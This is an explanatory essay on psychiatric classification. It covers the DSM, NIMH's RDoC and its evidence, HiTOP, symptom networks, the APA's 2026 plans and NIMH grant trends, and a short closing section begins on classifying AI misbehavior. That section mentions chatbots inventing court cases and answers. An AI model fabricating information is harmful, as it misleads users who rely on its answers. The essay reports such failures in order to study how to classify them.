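| Negative valence | Responses to unpleasant situations | Fear, anxiety, loss |
| Positive valence | Responses to rewarding situations | Reward responsiveness, reward learning, reward valuation |
| Cognitive systems | Thinking and perceiving | Attention, working memory, language |
| Social processes | Dealing with other people | Attachment, communication, understanding of others |
| Arousal and regulation | Alertness and the body's daily rhythms | Arousal, circadian rhythms, sleep |
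| Sensorimotor systems | Control of movement | Motor actions, habit, the sense of controlling one's actions |

The columns are "units of analysis", meaning kinds of evidence. They range from genes, molecules and cells, through brain circuits and bodily responses such as heart rate, to behavior and self-reports. Each entry in the table lists examples of what a researcher could measure.

The constructs can be finer than the DSM's symptoms. NIMH divides reward responsiveness into the anticipation of a reward, the initial response to it, and satiation (the change in its appeal as a person gets more of it). Someone who no longer looks forward to dinner but enjoys it when it comes has a different problem from someone who looks forward to dinner and then feels nothing. The DSM's "loss of interest or pleasure" covers both.

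A construct can enter the matrix only if there is evidence that it serves a function in behavior and that a brain circuit carries out that function. In *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC*, NIMH's own review of the project, Morris, Sanislow and colleagues (2022) accept that critics can reasonably call these criteria under-specified. Even a construct that clearly meets them is a dimension of function, not an established mechanism of disease. A weak response to reward, for example, might cause depression, result from it, or be a side effect of a drug. Classification by mechanism is therefore RDoC's goal, and the matrix lists functions in which researchers might find those mechanisms.

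### A study of reward, step by step

In a traditional study, researchers might recruit 100 people with depression and 100 healthy people, scan their brains while they have a chance to win money, and compare each group's average brain response. If the patients' average is lower, the researchers conclude that depression involves a weak response to reward. But they can't tell from the averages whether most patients have a slightly weak response or a few have a very weak one, nor can they tell whether the same weakness occurs in other disorders.

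An RDoC study of the same question could go like this:

1. Recruit people across diagnoses. The researchers invite everyone who comes to a clinic with symptoms of depression or anxiety, including people whose symptoms are too mild for a diagnosis. They record any DSM diagnoses but do not use them to decide who takes part.
2. Measure the response to reward in three ways. Participants fill in a questionnaire about pleasure. They do a task in which they can win money by pressing a button quickly. A scanner records activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds when people expect a reward.
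3. Check whether the three measures agree. If they do, the researchers combine them into one score for each person.
4. Model an outcome along that score, such as how much each person improves with treatment:

improvement = a + b × reward score + c × severity at the start

Here b is the extra improvement that goes with each additional point of reward score, among people who were equally ill at the start.

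5. Add the DSM diagnoses to the equation. If they make its predictions better, the labels contain information that the reward score misses.

The researchers can also check whether improvement drops sharply below some score, which would justify a cutoff there. NIMH's *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* allows groups and cutoffs as long as they come from the data.

Morris and colleagues describe one such study, in which patients with various anxiety disorders imagined the things they feared most while researchers measured their heart rate and startle response. Surprisingly, the patients with the weakest reactions had the most trouble in daily life. Diagnosis was only modestly related to the strength of the reaction, but it was still informative. About 70% of the strongest reactors had a specific fear, such as a phobia, and about 70% of the weakest had a disorder of general anxiety or misery.

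Other studies that Morris and colleagues cite found large differences within diagnoses. In one, 28% of patients with schizophrenia did about as well as healthy people on cognitive tests, although psychiatrists often regard schizophrenia as a disorder of severe cognitive impairment. In the same study, 46% of patients with psychotic bipolar disorder, which psychiatrists usually class as a mood disorder, had moderate or severe impairment. In another study, researchers grouped children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by emotional temperament. The irritable children had the most severe and lasting symptoms, and temperament predicted the children's outcomes better than the standard measures did.

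### When the measures disagree

An RDoC study depends on its measures agreeing with each other. In *Failure to Identify Robust Latent Variables of Positive or Negative Valence Processing*, Peng, Knotts and colleagues (2021) tested this with 225 adults from two clinics in California. All had significant symptoms of anxiety or depression, but they did not need a DSM diagnosis to take part. They filled in nine questionnaires, looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and did a frustrating tracing task that they could quit at any time. They also did two tasks in a scanner, one on fear learning and one on winning and losing money.

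Peng and colleagues then looked for factors, which are hidden variables that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. If people differ in a single underlying response to reward, those who report little pleasure should also tend to show a weak brain response to money, and one factor should account for both measurements.

They found 11 factors, but none of them extended beyond one kind of measurement in one task. Questionnaire scores grouped with other questionnaire scores, and brain responses to money grouped with other brain responses to money. When they analyzed each task separately, which let them include more people, they found one factor that linked persistence at the tracing task to heart rate. But it explained 89% of the variation in heart rate and only 0.2% of the variation in persistence, so it was almost entirely a heart rate factor.

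The study could have missed weak links, because only 118 people had complete data for the main analysis and the method sets small effects to zero. A follow-up analysis did find small associations between brain responses and questionnaires. But earlier studies had also found little agreement between questionnaires and behavioral tasks meant to measure the same thing, such as self-control or impulsivity. This disagreement is a serious problem for RDoC, because a construct is supposed to be one function that researchers can observe in several ways.

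Unreliable measurements may explain part of the disagreement. The reliability of a measurement such as a brain response is how consistently it ranks the same people on different occasions, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for perfect consistency. Low reliability weakens any correlation that researchers can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

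Suppose the true correlation between reported pleasure and the brain's response to reward is 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the brain measure has a reliability of 0.4. Researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.28 and think the brain response accounts for 8% of the variation in pleasure, when the true figure is 25%.

Brain tasks can be unreliable in this sense even when they produce the same average result every time. Researchers often choose a task because it activates the same region in nearly everyone. If people respond about equally, the small differences between them may be mostly noise. Such a task is good for studying what a brain region does but bad for telling one patient from another.

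NIMH knew it lacked good measures. Morris and colleagues report that a group NIMH convened to review tasks for the RDoC constructs found too little data on how consistent people's results were when they repeated a task. In 2018, ten years after the strategic plan called for reliable measures, NIMH was inviting grant applications to develop better tasks.

The way researchers calculate a brain response matters too. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method, tracks changes in blood oxygen, which mean little on their own, so researchers subtract the signal in one condition from the signal in another. In a money task, they might subtract the signal when nothing is at stake, or the signal when the participant could lose money. *Interactions between methodological and interindividual variability* reports that the relationship between brain response and behavior varies greatly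 with this choice, and that many fMRI studies have too few participants to detect the effects they look for. *Latent variables for region of interest activation* points out that differences between people's brain responses on the money task may reflect general arousal rather than a response to reward in particular.

RDoC therefore has a reliability problem too. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials often disagreed about who had depression, but the brain scans that researchers use instead of the diagnosis may be no more consistent.

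### NIMH's account by 2022

In the 2010 announcement, Insel and colleagues treated mental illnesses as disorders of brain circuits. They assumed that neuroscientists could identify the faulty circuits with existing kinds of tools, and that genetics and neuroscience would yield "biosignatures" to help doctors manage patients. They imagined a future doctor using brain imaging, genome sequencing and tests of fear learning to choose a treatment for anxiety. But they admitted that the project might fail, and they proposed to judge it by whether the new measurements could predict the course of an illness or its response to treatment.

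Twelve years later, NIMH's account was more cautious. The framework focused on brain circuits in 2010, but Morris and colleagues give no kind of measurement priority over the others. They prefer the term "units of analysis" to the 2010 article's "levels of analysis" because "levels" might suggest that psychology reduces to biology. *RDoC more than a decade later*, from Psychiatry at the Margins, notes that they also treat a person's development and environment as equal in importance to the domains and units of analysis.

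Morris and colleagues also worried that the matrix was turning into another prescriptive system like the ones RDoC was supposed to free researchers from. NIMH had added a sensorimotor domain to the original five and reorganized the constructs for reward, but science was moving too fast for committees to keep the matrix up to date. Morris and colleagues now ask researchers to treat its contents as examples.

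In 2013 Insel called RDoC "nothing less than a plan to transform clinical practice". Morris and colleagues write that its constructs do not necessarily define valid clinical entities, and that turning its findings into diagnoses would take further work. They count more than a thousand papers from grants under NIMH's RDoC funding programs and mention early drug trials. But they acknowledge that precision medicine has made the most progress with diseases in which genes lead directly to a biological mechanism. In mental disorders, many genes each have a small effect.

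The new account is more realistic but makes RDoC harder to test. If the domains are only examples, no study can prove them wrong. Researchers can still ask whether the domains are good examples, and whether another way of dividing up brain function would be a better place to start.

### Testing the domains with brain scans

In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025) tested the domains using brain activation maps. Each map shows which parts of the brain are more active, on average, when a group of people does a particular task. If the RDoC domains correspond to real brain systems, maps for tasks in the same domain should look alike.

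The researchers collected 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants, and matched the description of each task to an RDoC domain. About 70% of the maps were for cognitive tasks, so they built their models on a more balanced set of 37 and kept the other 47 to check the results. None of the maps fitted the arousal domain, which left five domains to test.

They compared the RDoC domains with eight groups that a statistical procedure found in the maps. They tried each approach with and without an extra general factor, which represents activity common to most of the tasks.

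The RDoC domains did capture something real, since 32 of the 37 maps were clearly related to the domain the researchers had assigned them to. But the data-driven model with a general factor fitted better overall. A model built from a set of data nearly always fits that data better than one a committee drew up in advance, so the more important test was on new maps. The model with a general factor also fitted best overall on the 47 maps the researchers had kept back. On a separate collection of 36 maps built from published results, a data-driven model without the general factor beat the RDoC domains.

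The sensorimotor domain corresponded closely to one data-driven group, but the cognitive and negative valence domains were each spread over several. Within the cognitive domain, for example, attention and working memory fell into different groups.

These results do not establish that the data-driven model is right. Quah and colleagues say that its overall fit was "not optimal", and the version without a general factor fit the 47 maps unexpectedly poorly. The general factor may partly reflect the use of pictures or text in most scanner tasks. All the participants were healthy, and group-average maps can't show how individual brains differ.

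Quah, Madsen and colleagues later addressed the averaging problem in *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*. They fitted separate models to each of 741 healthy adults who had done seven tasks in a scanner. The data-driven models again did better than the RDoC models. In the first group of 412 people, their average error on a standard measure was 0.159, compared with 0.207 for the RDoC models. On a second measure, where higher is better, they scored 0.789 and the RDoC models scored 0.613. Researchers usually want an error below about 0.08 and a score above about 0.90 on the second measure, so neither kind of model described individual brains well. The second group of 329 people showed the same pattern.

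*Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, the revised version by Quah, Pirzada and colleagues, adds patients with ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The severity of their symptoms was related to how closely their brain activity matched the data-driven patterns, but its relationship to the RDoC domains was weaker or absent. This is the most important of these findings for psychiatry, although it does not show that the brain patterns cause the symptoms.

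NIMH itself funded this research, according to the Brain Dynamics Lab's *Data-driven validation of the NIMH RDoC framework*. The results count against the domains' current boundaries, but not against studying mental functions instead of diagnoses. They also suggest that researchers could reify RDoC's domains as they reified the DSM's categories. Comorbidity may also return in a new form. *Integrating Insults* notes that RDoC's functions are often correlated, much as DSM disorders tend to occur together, and that the matrix does little to represent these relationships.

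### Can a mind malfunction in a healthy brain?

The 2010 version of RDoC also faces a more basic objection, which better brain maps would not answer. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield denies that every mental disorder must be a brain disorder. He compares the mind to software and the brain to hardware, since a program can have a bug while the computer that runs it works perfectly. *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* (Jurjako, 2024) sets out the argument and the main replies.

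Wakefield accepts that all mental states depend on the brain, but he argues that a mental process can fail at its job even when every part of the brain is working as it should. His example is a gosling, which becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees after hatching. This is normally its mother, but if it is a fox, the gosling follows the fox and dies. In Wakefield's view, the gosling's brain cells stored an image of whatever passed by, as they always do. The fault lies in what the image represents, and a purely physical description of the brain would not reveal it. Similarly, a person might have depression because of entrenched negative thoughts, even though nothing is physically wrong with their brain.

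One reply is that nothing in the gosling malfunctioned and it was unlucky in its surroundings. A person can't breathe in space without a spacesuit, but that doesn't mean their lungs are faulty. Wakefield answers that the gosling's case is different because attachment to the wrong animal permanently disrupts its development. This is not fully convincing, since a process can work normally and still have permanent bad effects. A child who grows up among people who fear doctors may learn a lifelong fear of them through a healthy ability to learn from others.

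The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg disputes the comparison with computers. Engineers design hardware and software separately, so each can fail by its own standard. But evolution shaped the brain through what it enabled animals to do, rather than designing the brain first and adding a mind later. If goslings have these brain circuits because the circuits attached earlier goslings to their mothers, then circuits that attach a gosling to a fox are failing at their function, and the gosling has a brain dysfunction after all.

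Jurjako adds that Wakefield's conclusion depends on how he defines a brain dysfunction. Wakefield counts a dysfunction as a brain dysfunction only if scientists can describe it fully in anatomical and physiological terms, without mentioning what any brain state represents. Jurjako sees no good reason for this restriction and argues that it does not match how psychiatrists work.

Fagerberg and Jurjako make the stronger case about what to call a brain dysfunction, but Wakefield's example still raises a practical problem. Someone who scanned the gosling's brain might find a normal circuit holding a normal image, and would have to know that the image was of a fox to see what had gone wrong. Similarly, a scan may show that a patient reacts strongly to threats, but not whether the patient's home is in fact dangerous. This is a good objection to NIMH's 2010 version of RDoC, which put brain circuits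 at the center of the classification. It is a weaker objection to the 2022 version, which gives a person's environment and self-reports as much weight as brain measurements. Morris and colleagues quote a related criticism by the psychologist Howard Berenbaum: "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless". They reply that RDoC does not limit researchers to functions people share with animals.

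## The case for keeping several classifications

The DSM and RDoC both have serious faults, but they are meant for different jobs. A doctor needs a diagnosis by the end of an appointment, and an insurer needs a code that means the same thing next year. A scientist looking for causes needs to regroup patients whenever the evidence changes. Pluralists think that no single classification can do all these jobs well, and that psychiatry should keep several and use each where it works best, without requiring any of them to be the true one.

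Some groupings are still better than others. A botanist puts the tomato in the same genus as the potato, while a cook puts it with the salad vegetables. Both rely on facts about tomatoes, and each would make mistakes with the other's system. But classing tomatoes as mushrooms would be wrong for both purposes.

Pluralists can accept the DSM and still object to making it the only classification. If everybody uses one manual, the committee revising it has to favor either the people who need stable criteria or the researchers who want the criteria to follow the evidence.

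### What kind of thing is a disorder?

The psychologist Peter Zachar supplied much of the philosophy behind this position. He argues that psychiatric disorders are "practical kinds", which Psychiatric Times describes as stable patterns that people identify and classify according to their scientific goals and interests. He contrasts them with natural kinds, which exist regardless of anyone's interests. Gold is a natural kind because every atom of it has 79 protons. On Zachar's view, psychiatrists discover the patterns but choose which ones to name and where to set their boundaries.

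The DSM's threshold for depression was one such choice. Robert Spitzer said he required five symptoms because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much", as Awais Aftab recalls in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026). Aftab accepts that a best guess can be a reasonable start. But he can't see what the cutoff for depression is meant to achieve, whereas doctors set the cutoff for high blood pressure to manage the risk of heart disease. If depression is a practical kind, psychiatrists could choose a cutoff for each purpose. They might require four symptoms when screening, so that they miss few people, and seven for a trial of a risky drug.

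Zachar's account leaves open why some patterns are useful and others are not. He later offered an answer with Kendler and Craver in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2010), which proposes that a disorder is a cluster of symptoms held together by biological, psychological or social mechanisms that reinforce each other. In depression, for example, hopeless thoughts might lead someone to avoid friends, and the loneliness might make the thoughts worse. Patients with the disorder resemble each other without all sharing one essential feature, much as members of a species do. A diagnosis is useful because the mechanisms behind the cluster are stable, so what doctors learn from one patient tends to hold for the next.

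This seems to favor classifying by mechanism after all. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, De Canson (2026) argues for classifying diseases this way in medicine generally. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells destroy the sheath that insulates nerve fibers. This process explains why patients lose vision, why scans show lesions, why drugs that suppress the immune system often help, and why disability tends to get worse. She concludes that two people have the same disease if the same mechanism underlies their illness. The mechanism is the process that keeps the illness going, not the event that started it, so lung cancer and heart disease are different diseases even when smoking led to both.

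De Canson replies to critics who point out how much depression and anxiety overlap. She says that if the two disorders are not separate natural kinds, it follows only that the real psychiatric diseases don't match the current labels. However, she argues only that if diseases are natural kinds, mechanisms define them, and she doesn't try to prove that all diseases are.

The philosopher Carl Craver, one of Kendler's co-authors, had already explained why mechanisms alone may not settle how to classify. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), he argues that people who classify by mechanism still have to make three decisions that depend partly on convention: which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

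Malaria can illustrate all three, even though doctors know its cause:

- A doctor who wants to kill the parasite will define the disease by the infection. One who is treating severe anemia may group it with other conditions that destroy red blood cells.
- Two species of the parasite both invade red blood cells, but one can also lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse months later, so patients need a second drug. Whether this is one mechanism or two depends on whether the doctor is treating today's fever or preventing the next one.
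- A public health official who drains swamps will count the mosquito as part of the mechanism, while a hospital doctor has no reason to.

Onishi and Serpico examine two attempts by other philosophers to avoid this problem. The first defines kinds by stable clusters of properties and leaves out causes, but such a definition contains too little information to support some of the predictions scientists make. The second replaces the mechanism with a diagram of a whole causal network, but human interests still influence the choice of what to include.

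Craver's argument shows that knowing the mechanisms would not by itself produce one classification, but it doesn't show that the choice of classification would matter much in practice. The choice matters little for malaria, because every case involves the parasite and most people who deal with the disease care about that. It probably matters more for depression, where many small causes seem to combine. If researchers found a few dominant causes of mental illness, a classification based on them would suit most purposes, and the case for keeping several would be much weaker.

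### HiTOP: a hierarchy of symptoms

The researchers behind HiTOP keep the DSM's focus on symptoms but replace its categories with dimensions. They collect answers about many symptoms from large numbers of people, and use factor analysis to find dimensions that account for which symptoms occur together. They then arrange the dimensions from broad to narrow:

1. A general factor, or "p-factor", reflects a tendency toward mental health problems of all kinds.
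2. Spectra cover large groups of problems. The internalizing spectrum, for example, includes depression and anxiety.
3. Subfactors divide the spectra. Distress and fear are separate subfactors of internalizing.
4. Syndromes are about as broad as DSM diagnoses.
5. Symptom components and personality traits are the narrowest level.

A small example shows how factor analysis works. Suppose that the correlation between insomnia and fatigue is 0.60, between insomnia and poor concentration 0.54, and between fatigue and poor concentration 0.58. If one hidden factor explains all three, each symptom has a "loading", which is its correlation with the factor, and:

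correlation between two symptoms = loading of the first × loading of the second

Loadings of 0.75 for insomnia, 0.80 for fatigue and 0.72 for poor concentration fit the data, because 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54 and 0.80 × 0.72 is about 0.58. Researchers could then replace the three symptom scores with one distress score.

HiTOP's dimensions have to meet a higher standard than the severity scores doctors already use. In Psychiatric Times, Aftab describes three meanings of "dimension" from Hopwood and colleagues. In the loosest sense, any symptom count is a dimension. In a stricter sense, the symptoms must also fit a single factor. In the strictest sense, researchers must also be able to distinguish that factor from related ones, as they can with distress and fear. Psychiatrists who say they want a more dimensional DSM may mean any of these.

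HiTOP makes comorbidity easier to understand. A patient whose DSM record lists major depression and generalized anxiety disorder may score high on distress, and the doctor doesn't have to suppose that the patient has two diseases. But HiTOP also loses some distinctions that doctors need. *Navigating Diagnostic Pluralism*, by Aftab, Allen Frances and two colleagues, points out that HiTOP doesn't currently separate bipolar depression from ordinary depression, although the two call for different drugs. HiTOP also doesn't include a step for ruling out a physical illness or drug use as the cause of the symptoms, which is an important part of a DSM diagnosis.

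Experts still make some of the decisions in HiTOP. Zautra (2024), in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis*, notes that HiTOP's developers describe their method as putting evidence over experts. Yet they relied on expert judgment as well as factor analysis for the p-factor and for separating bodily complaints from the internalizing spectrum.

### Symptoms that cause each other

The three correlations in the example have another possible explanation. Poor sleep makes people tired, and both poor sleep and tiredness make it hard to concentrate. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in insomnia raises fatigue by 0.6 standard deviations. Suppose also that insomnia directly worsens concentration by 0.3, and fatigue worsens it by 0.4. Then:

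- insomnia and fatigue correlate at 0.60
- insomnia and poor concentration correlate at 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54
- fatigue and poor concentration correlate at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

These are the same correlations as before, but no hidden factor produces them.

The network approach gained ground through the work of the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his colleagues in the Netherlands. They hypothesize that depression consists of symptoms that cause one another. The DSM and HiTOP both treat symptoms as signs of an underlying syndrome or dimension, but the network approach does not require one.

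Researchers draw the symptoms as points (nodes) and the statistical links between them as lines (edges). Zautra explains how such a network can stay active after its original cause has gone. A man might lose his job, sleep badly, become exhausted and stop seeing his friends. If each problem worsens the others enough, he may remain depressed even after he finds a new job. Networks can also overlap, and insomnia may be a "bridge symptom" that allows depression to set off anxiety. This would explain why patients often have both, without assuming a shared hidden cause.

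An experiment could in principle tell the two explanations apart. If researchers treat only the insomnia, fatigue and concentration should also improve under the network model. Under the one-factor model, they should improve only if the treatment also reduces the underlying distress. But few treatments affect only one symptom. Therapy for insomnia might relieve distress directly, and a sleeping pill might cause fatigue the next day. Both explanations could also be partly right.

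The network approach complicates the choice between symptoms and mechanisms because it treats the interaction of symptoms as the mechanism. A doctor might learn more about what keeps a patient ill by asking how the symptoms affect each other than by ordering a brain scan. The approach also complicates the choice between categories and dimensions. *Navigating Diagnostic Pluralism* suggests that symptoms may sustain each other only above a certain level. Depression scores could then vary smoothly across a population even though a patient switches fairly suddenly between well and ill. HiTOP would describe the population better, and the DSM's yes-or-no diagnosis would come closer to describing the patient.

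So far the network approach is mainly a way of doing research. No organization runs it, and it hasn't produced a list of disorders that a doctor could use instead of the DSM.

### The APA's plan for a new DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) proposed to include more of these kinds of information in its manual. A committee chaired by the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo set out the plan in five papers, according to the association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The committee also suggested changing the manual's name to the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual.

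The DSM committee's reasoning is partly pluralist. As Aftab reports in Psychiatric Times, the committee accepts that the DSM's diagnoses are not natural kinds, but thinks doctors can't wait for perfect knowledge before they diagnose anyone. It wants to keep categories because doctors choose among a limited number of treatments. DSM-III left out causes, and the committee is considering a manual that would treat biology, environment and their interaction as key determinants of mental disorders. It would also revise the manual continuously online instead of waiting years between editions.

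A subcommittee led by the psychiatrist Dost Öngür proposed four domains for each patient's assessment and gave an example. The patient is grieving, traumatized and drinking heavily:

| Domain | What a doctor would record | The example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and economic circumstances, development, physical illness, daily functioning and quality of life | Low income, possible job loss, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome |
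| Biology | Brain scans, genetics, cognitive tests and other biological measurements | A strong response in the amygdala, a brain region involved in reacting to threats |
| Diagnoses | A broad category or a specific disorder, with its severity | Prolonged grief disorder, PTSD with dissociative symptoms, alcohol use disorder |
| Transdiagnostic features | Problems that occur across many diagnoses | Anxiety |

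This record would help a doctor more than the three diagnoses alone. It shows that the patient may soon lose a job, and it includes the anxiety without counting it as a fourth disorder. A doctor with only ten minutes could record a broad category, such as a trauma-related disorder, and make a more specific diagnosis later. People who record AI failures could use the same format, with separate fields for what the model did and what probably caused it.

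The biology domain is mostly empty for now. The subcommittee on biomarkers, or biological signs of a disorder, says only those for Alzheimer's disease have been accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. It names four promising candidates: psychosis biotypes, genetic risk scores, signs of inflammation in the blood, and patterns of brain activity in depression. According to Psychiatric Times' *Envisioning a New Diagnostic Manual* (2026), Jonathan Alpert, the committee's vice chair, describes the domain as a placeholder for future findings.

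Including the example patient's brain scan therefore looks premature. The committee has not shown that a strong amygdala response should change this patient's treatment, and individual brain measurements are often unreliable. A doctor who sees the scan result in an official record might still take it as the explanation for the PTSD. The APA could reduce this risk by leaving the domain blank until a biomarker passes its tests.

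Also in Psychiatric Times, Aftab objects that the plan has no place for psychological factors, such as personality traits, habits of thought and the way a patient relates to other people, which therapists use to decide on treatment. He would add a fifth domain for them and put HiTOP in the manual's appendix as a recognized alternative. But DSM-5 already offered dimensional symptom measures in a back section, and many readers treated them as optional. They could easily treat HiTOP the same way.

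Even if the APA adopts all four domains, doctors will probably keep organizing their work around the diagnoses. *Navigating Diagnostic Pluralism* notes that nearly all treatment guidelines and drug approvals refer to DSM or ICD categories, so a doctor who assesses a patient with HiTOP still has to translate the result into a diagnosis. Surveys suggest that most clinicians use the official manuals for paperwork and billing even when they are unhappy with them. Aftab, Frances and their colleagues conclude that other systems should supplement the official one, which remains necessary as a shared language.

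### Did RDoC change what researchers study?

Keeping several classifications in research also depends on funding. If funders support only studies of DSM disorders, the alternatives remain mostly proposals. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) examined 8,897 research grants that NIMH first funded between 2003 and 2023, worth $17.7 billion in 2023 dollars. Perlis had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, read each grant's title and abstract and score how far the project focused on each RDoC domain and how far its aims brought several diagnoses together.

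To check the model, Perlis scored 150 randomly chosen abstracts for each item without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 on whether a grant was transdiagnostic and between 0.64 and 0.83 on the RDoC domains. That is good enough to show broad trends, but the model will have misclassified many individual grants.

The transdiagnostic share of grants rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year, or roughly 22 points over two decades. Over the whole period, a fifth of the grants were transdiagnostic. The share that focused on responses to reward rose by about half a point a year, and the shares that focused on fear and loss, on thinking, and on social processes rose more slowly.

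Perlis thinks these trends suggest that NIMH's promotion of RDoC had the intended effect. That is plausible, since NIMH publicly encouraged this kind of research, but the evidence is indirect:

- The study begins six years before work on the framework started, and an average yearly rise doesn't show whether growth sped up afterward.
- Perlis did not compare NIMH with a funder that had no such program, so the whole field may have been moving in the same direction.
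- A grant can be transdiagnostic without using RDoC. A trial of one therapy for both depression and anxiety would count, and so would many studies based on HiTOP or symptom networks.
- Rejected applications are not public. The rise could mean that scientists proposed more of these projects, that reviewers came to prefer them, or both.

Perlis also found that transdiagnostic grants led to about 2.4 more papers each than other grants, when the average for all grants was about 11. But their odds of producing a patent were 63% lower. If 3% of other grants led to a patent, for example, about 1.1% of transdiagnostic grants would. Perlis adjusted for the year, type and size of the grant, and for whether it had more than one lead scientist.

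He speculates that journals and readers may be enthusiastic about new perspectives, while studies that combine several diagnoses are harder to turn into patentable technology. The kind of research may also matter, since a laboratory team working on one drug target is more likely to file a patent than a team that interviews patients with five different diagnoses, whatever classification each team uses. Patents were rare, with only 229 grants producing any, and an effective new talking therapy might never lead to one.

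Research across diagnoses therefore grew alongside research on particular disorders and led to many papers. Neither papers nor patents show whether patients benefited, so NIMH can't tell from these results which kind of grant was the better investment.

### Can anyone compare classifications with different standards?

Zautra argues that having several frameworks creates a problem of "disparate validation". Each has its own idea of what makes a classification valid, so a finding that counts as strong evidence in one may count for little in another. He summarizes their standards this way:

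| Framework | What validity mainly means |
|---|---|
| DSM | A diagnosis predicts what will happen to patients and helps doctors treat them. |
| HiTOP | A dimension accurately accounts for how symptoms occur together. |
| Network approach | A theory of how symptoms affect each other survives testing. |
| RDoC | Researchers can link a function or disorder to biology. |

People could agree on every fact about a group of patients with major depression and still disagree about whether the diagnosis is valid. A defender of the DSM can say it is valid because it helps predict the course of the illness and its response to treatment. A HiTOP researcher can object that it mixes several dimensions, and a network researcher can say there is no underlying disease to validate. Someone who shares Thomas Insel's 2013 view will object that it lacks a biological basis.

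Zautra finds the same problem in a dispute that began in 2021. The psychologist Gerald Haeffel and his colleagues criticized HiTOP because it starts from data instead of a theory and, they said, can't be proved wrong. They also objected to treating a model's fit to the data as evidence of validity. HiTOP's supporters answered that their method produces coherent, distinct dimensions, and that researchers can test hypotheses by how well they fit the data. The critics were not persuaded, because they had already rejected fit as evidence of validity.

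Combining the frameworks may not help. Some researchers have proposed using RDoC studies to look for the biology behind HiTOP's dimensions. Zautra doubts this can work, because the two groups would have to agree on which experiments are best and when two experiments measure the same thing. A HiTOP dimension is a statistical pattern in people's answers, while an RDoC construct is a function that some brain circuit carries out. Peng and colleagues had difficulty linking questionnaires to brain responses, which gives his doubts some support.

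His own solution is for each group to state its standards clearly and keep criticizing the others, but to stop looking for one definition of validity or expecting consensus. He calls this "interactive pluralism" and compares it to learning several languages. For practical comparisons, he suggests the groups agree on standards of usefulness, such as how well a classification predicts the course of an illness or its response to treatment.

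This is a good solution, and it makes the problem look less serious than Zautra's phrase "new validity crisis" implies. Suppose four teams assess the same 1,000 patients, each with its own system, and predict who will recover within a year. Anyone can count which team made the fewest mistakes without first deciding what depression is. Zautra also notes that HiTOP and RDoC researchers both eventually return to the kinds of evidence Robins and Guze proposed, including the course of illness and response to treatment, so they already share part of a standard.

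The teams would still have to agree on what counts as recovery. Defining it as no longer meeting the DSM criteria for depression may give the DSM an advantage, while using a questionnaire about distress may favor HiTOP. Outcomes that don't come from any of the four systems, such as returning to work or being readmitted to hospital, would make the test fairer. The system that best predicts recovery might also differ from the one that best predicts suicide attempts, as pluralists would expect.

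### Does pluralism protect bad diagnoses?

Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo make a different objection in Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026). They think the committee is adding biology and social context to diagnoses without first asking whether the diagnoses are real. They put validity before everything else and want evidence, not professional consensus, to decide it. They would judge each diagnosis by a short version of Robins and Guze's list: symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers. The more of these agree, the more valid they consider the diagnosis.

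Some critics of the DSM say that researchers in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses, and that within two years DSM-III had expanded the list to 292. They call the other 278 invalid and accuse later committees of keeping most of them. They compare the result to a dictionary full of false definitions, which is worse than no dictionary because it misleads people. They also suspect that the APA keeps revising the manual partly for the money from sales.

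Their numbers show at most that 278 diagnoses were unvalidated, not that they were false. Kendell and Jablensky's distinction between "unproven" and "invalid" applies here. Expert judgment is also hard to avoid, as the conflicting evidence about schizophrenia showed, and the developers of HiTOP and RDoC relied on it too.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo offer three alternatives. Ruffalo would rank diagnoses by the strength of their evidence, and Ghaemi would replace the DSM with new research criteria. They think the best option may be the third, which is to abolish the manual and let doctors rely on textbooks and research, as other specialists do. Insurers could keep using ICD codes. But textbooks can define the same disorder differently, and American psychiatrists disagreed badly before 1980, when they lacked detailed common criteria. Ruffalo also co-wrote *Navigating Diagnostic Pluralism*, which argues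 that an official classification is needed, although the ICD could fill that role.

The critics are right about one danger of pluralism. If no diagnosis has to be true, a committee can defend almost any of them as useful to somebody. Critics and pluralists nearly agree on the remedy, which is to demand evidence of usefulness. In Psychiatric Times, Aftab complains that the DSM makes all its diagnoses look equally well founded, although schizophrenia has far more evidence behind it than disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a diagnosis for severely irritable children. He suggests that the new manual summarize, for each disorder, how well doctors agree on it, what it predicts and whether patients keep the diagnosis over time. The APA already has figures on agreement for some disorders from its DSM-5 field trials.

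## How AI misbehavior is classified by behavior and by mechanism

Researchers have classified AI misbehavior both by behavior and by mechanism, and several of their classifications borrow openly from psychiatry and medicine. Most date from 2025 or 2026, and few have been seriously tested.

### Why behavior is the easier place to start

Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case can report it without knowing anything about neural networks. Most users, journalists and regulators can't examine a model's network or training data, but they can save the conversation, which is enough to classify the failure by behavior.

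Behavioral labels also apply to models that work differently inside. A tester can ask two companies' models the same questions and count how often each one invents an answer, even if the companies trained them in different ways. The counts stay comparable when a company replaces its model with a new one.

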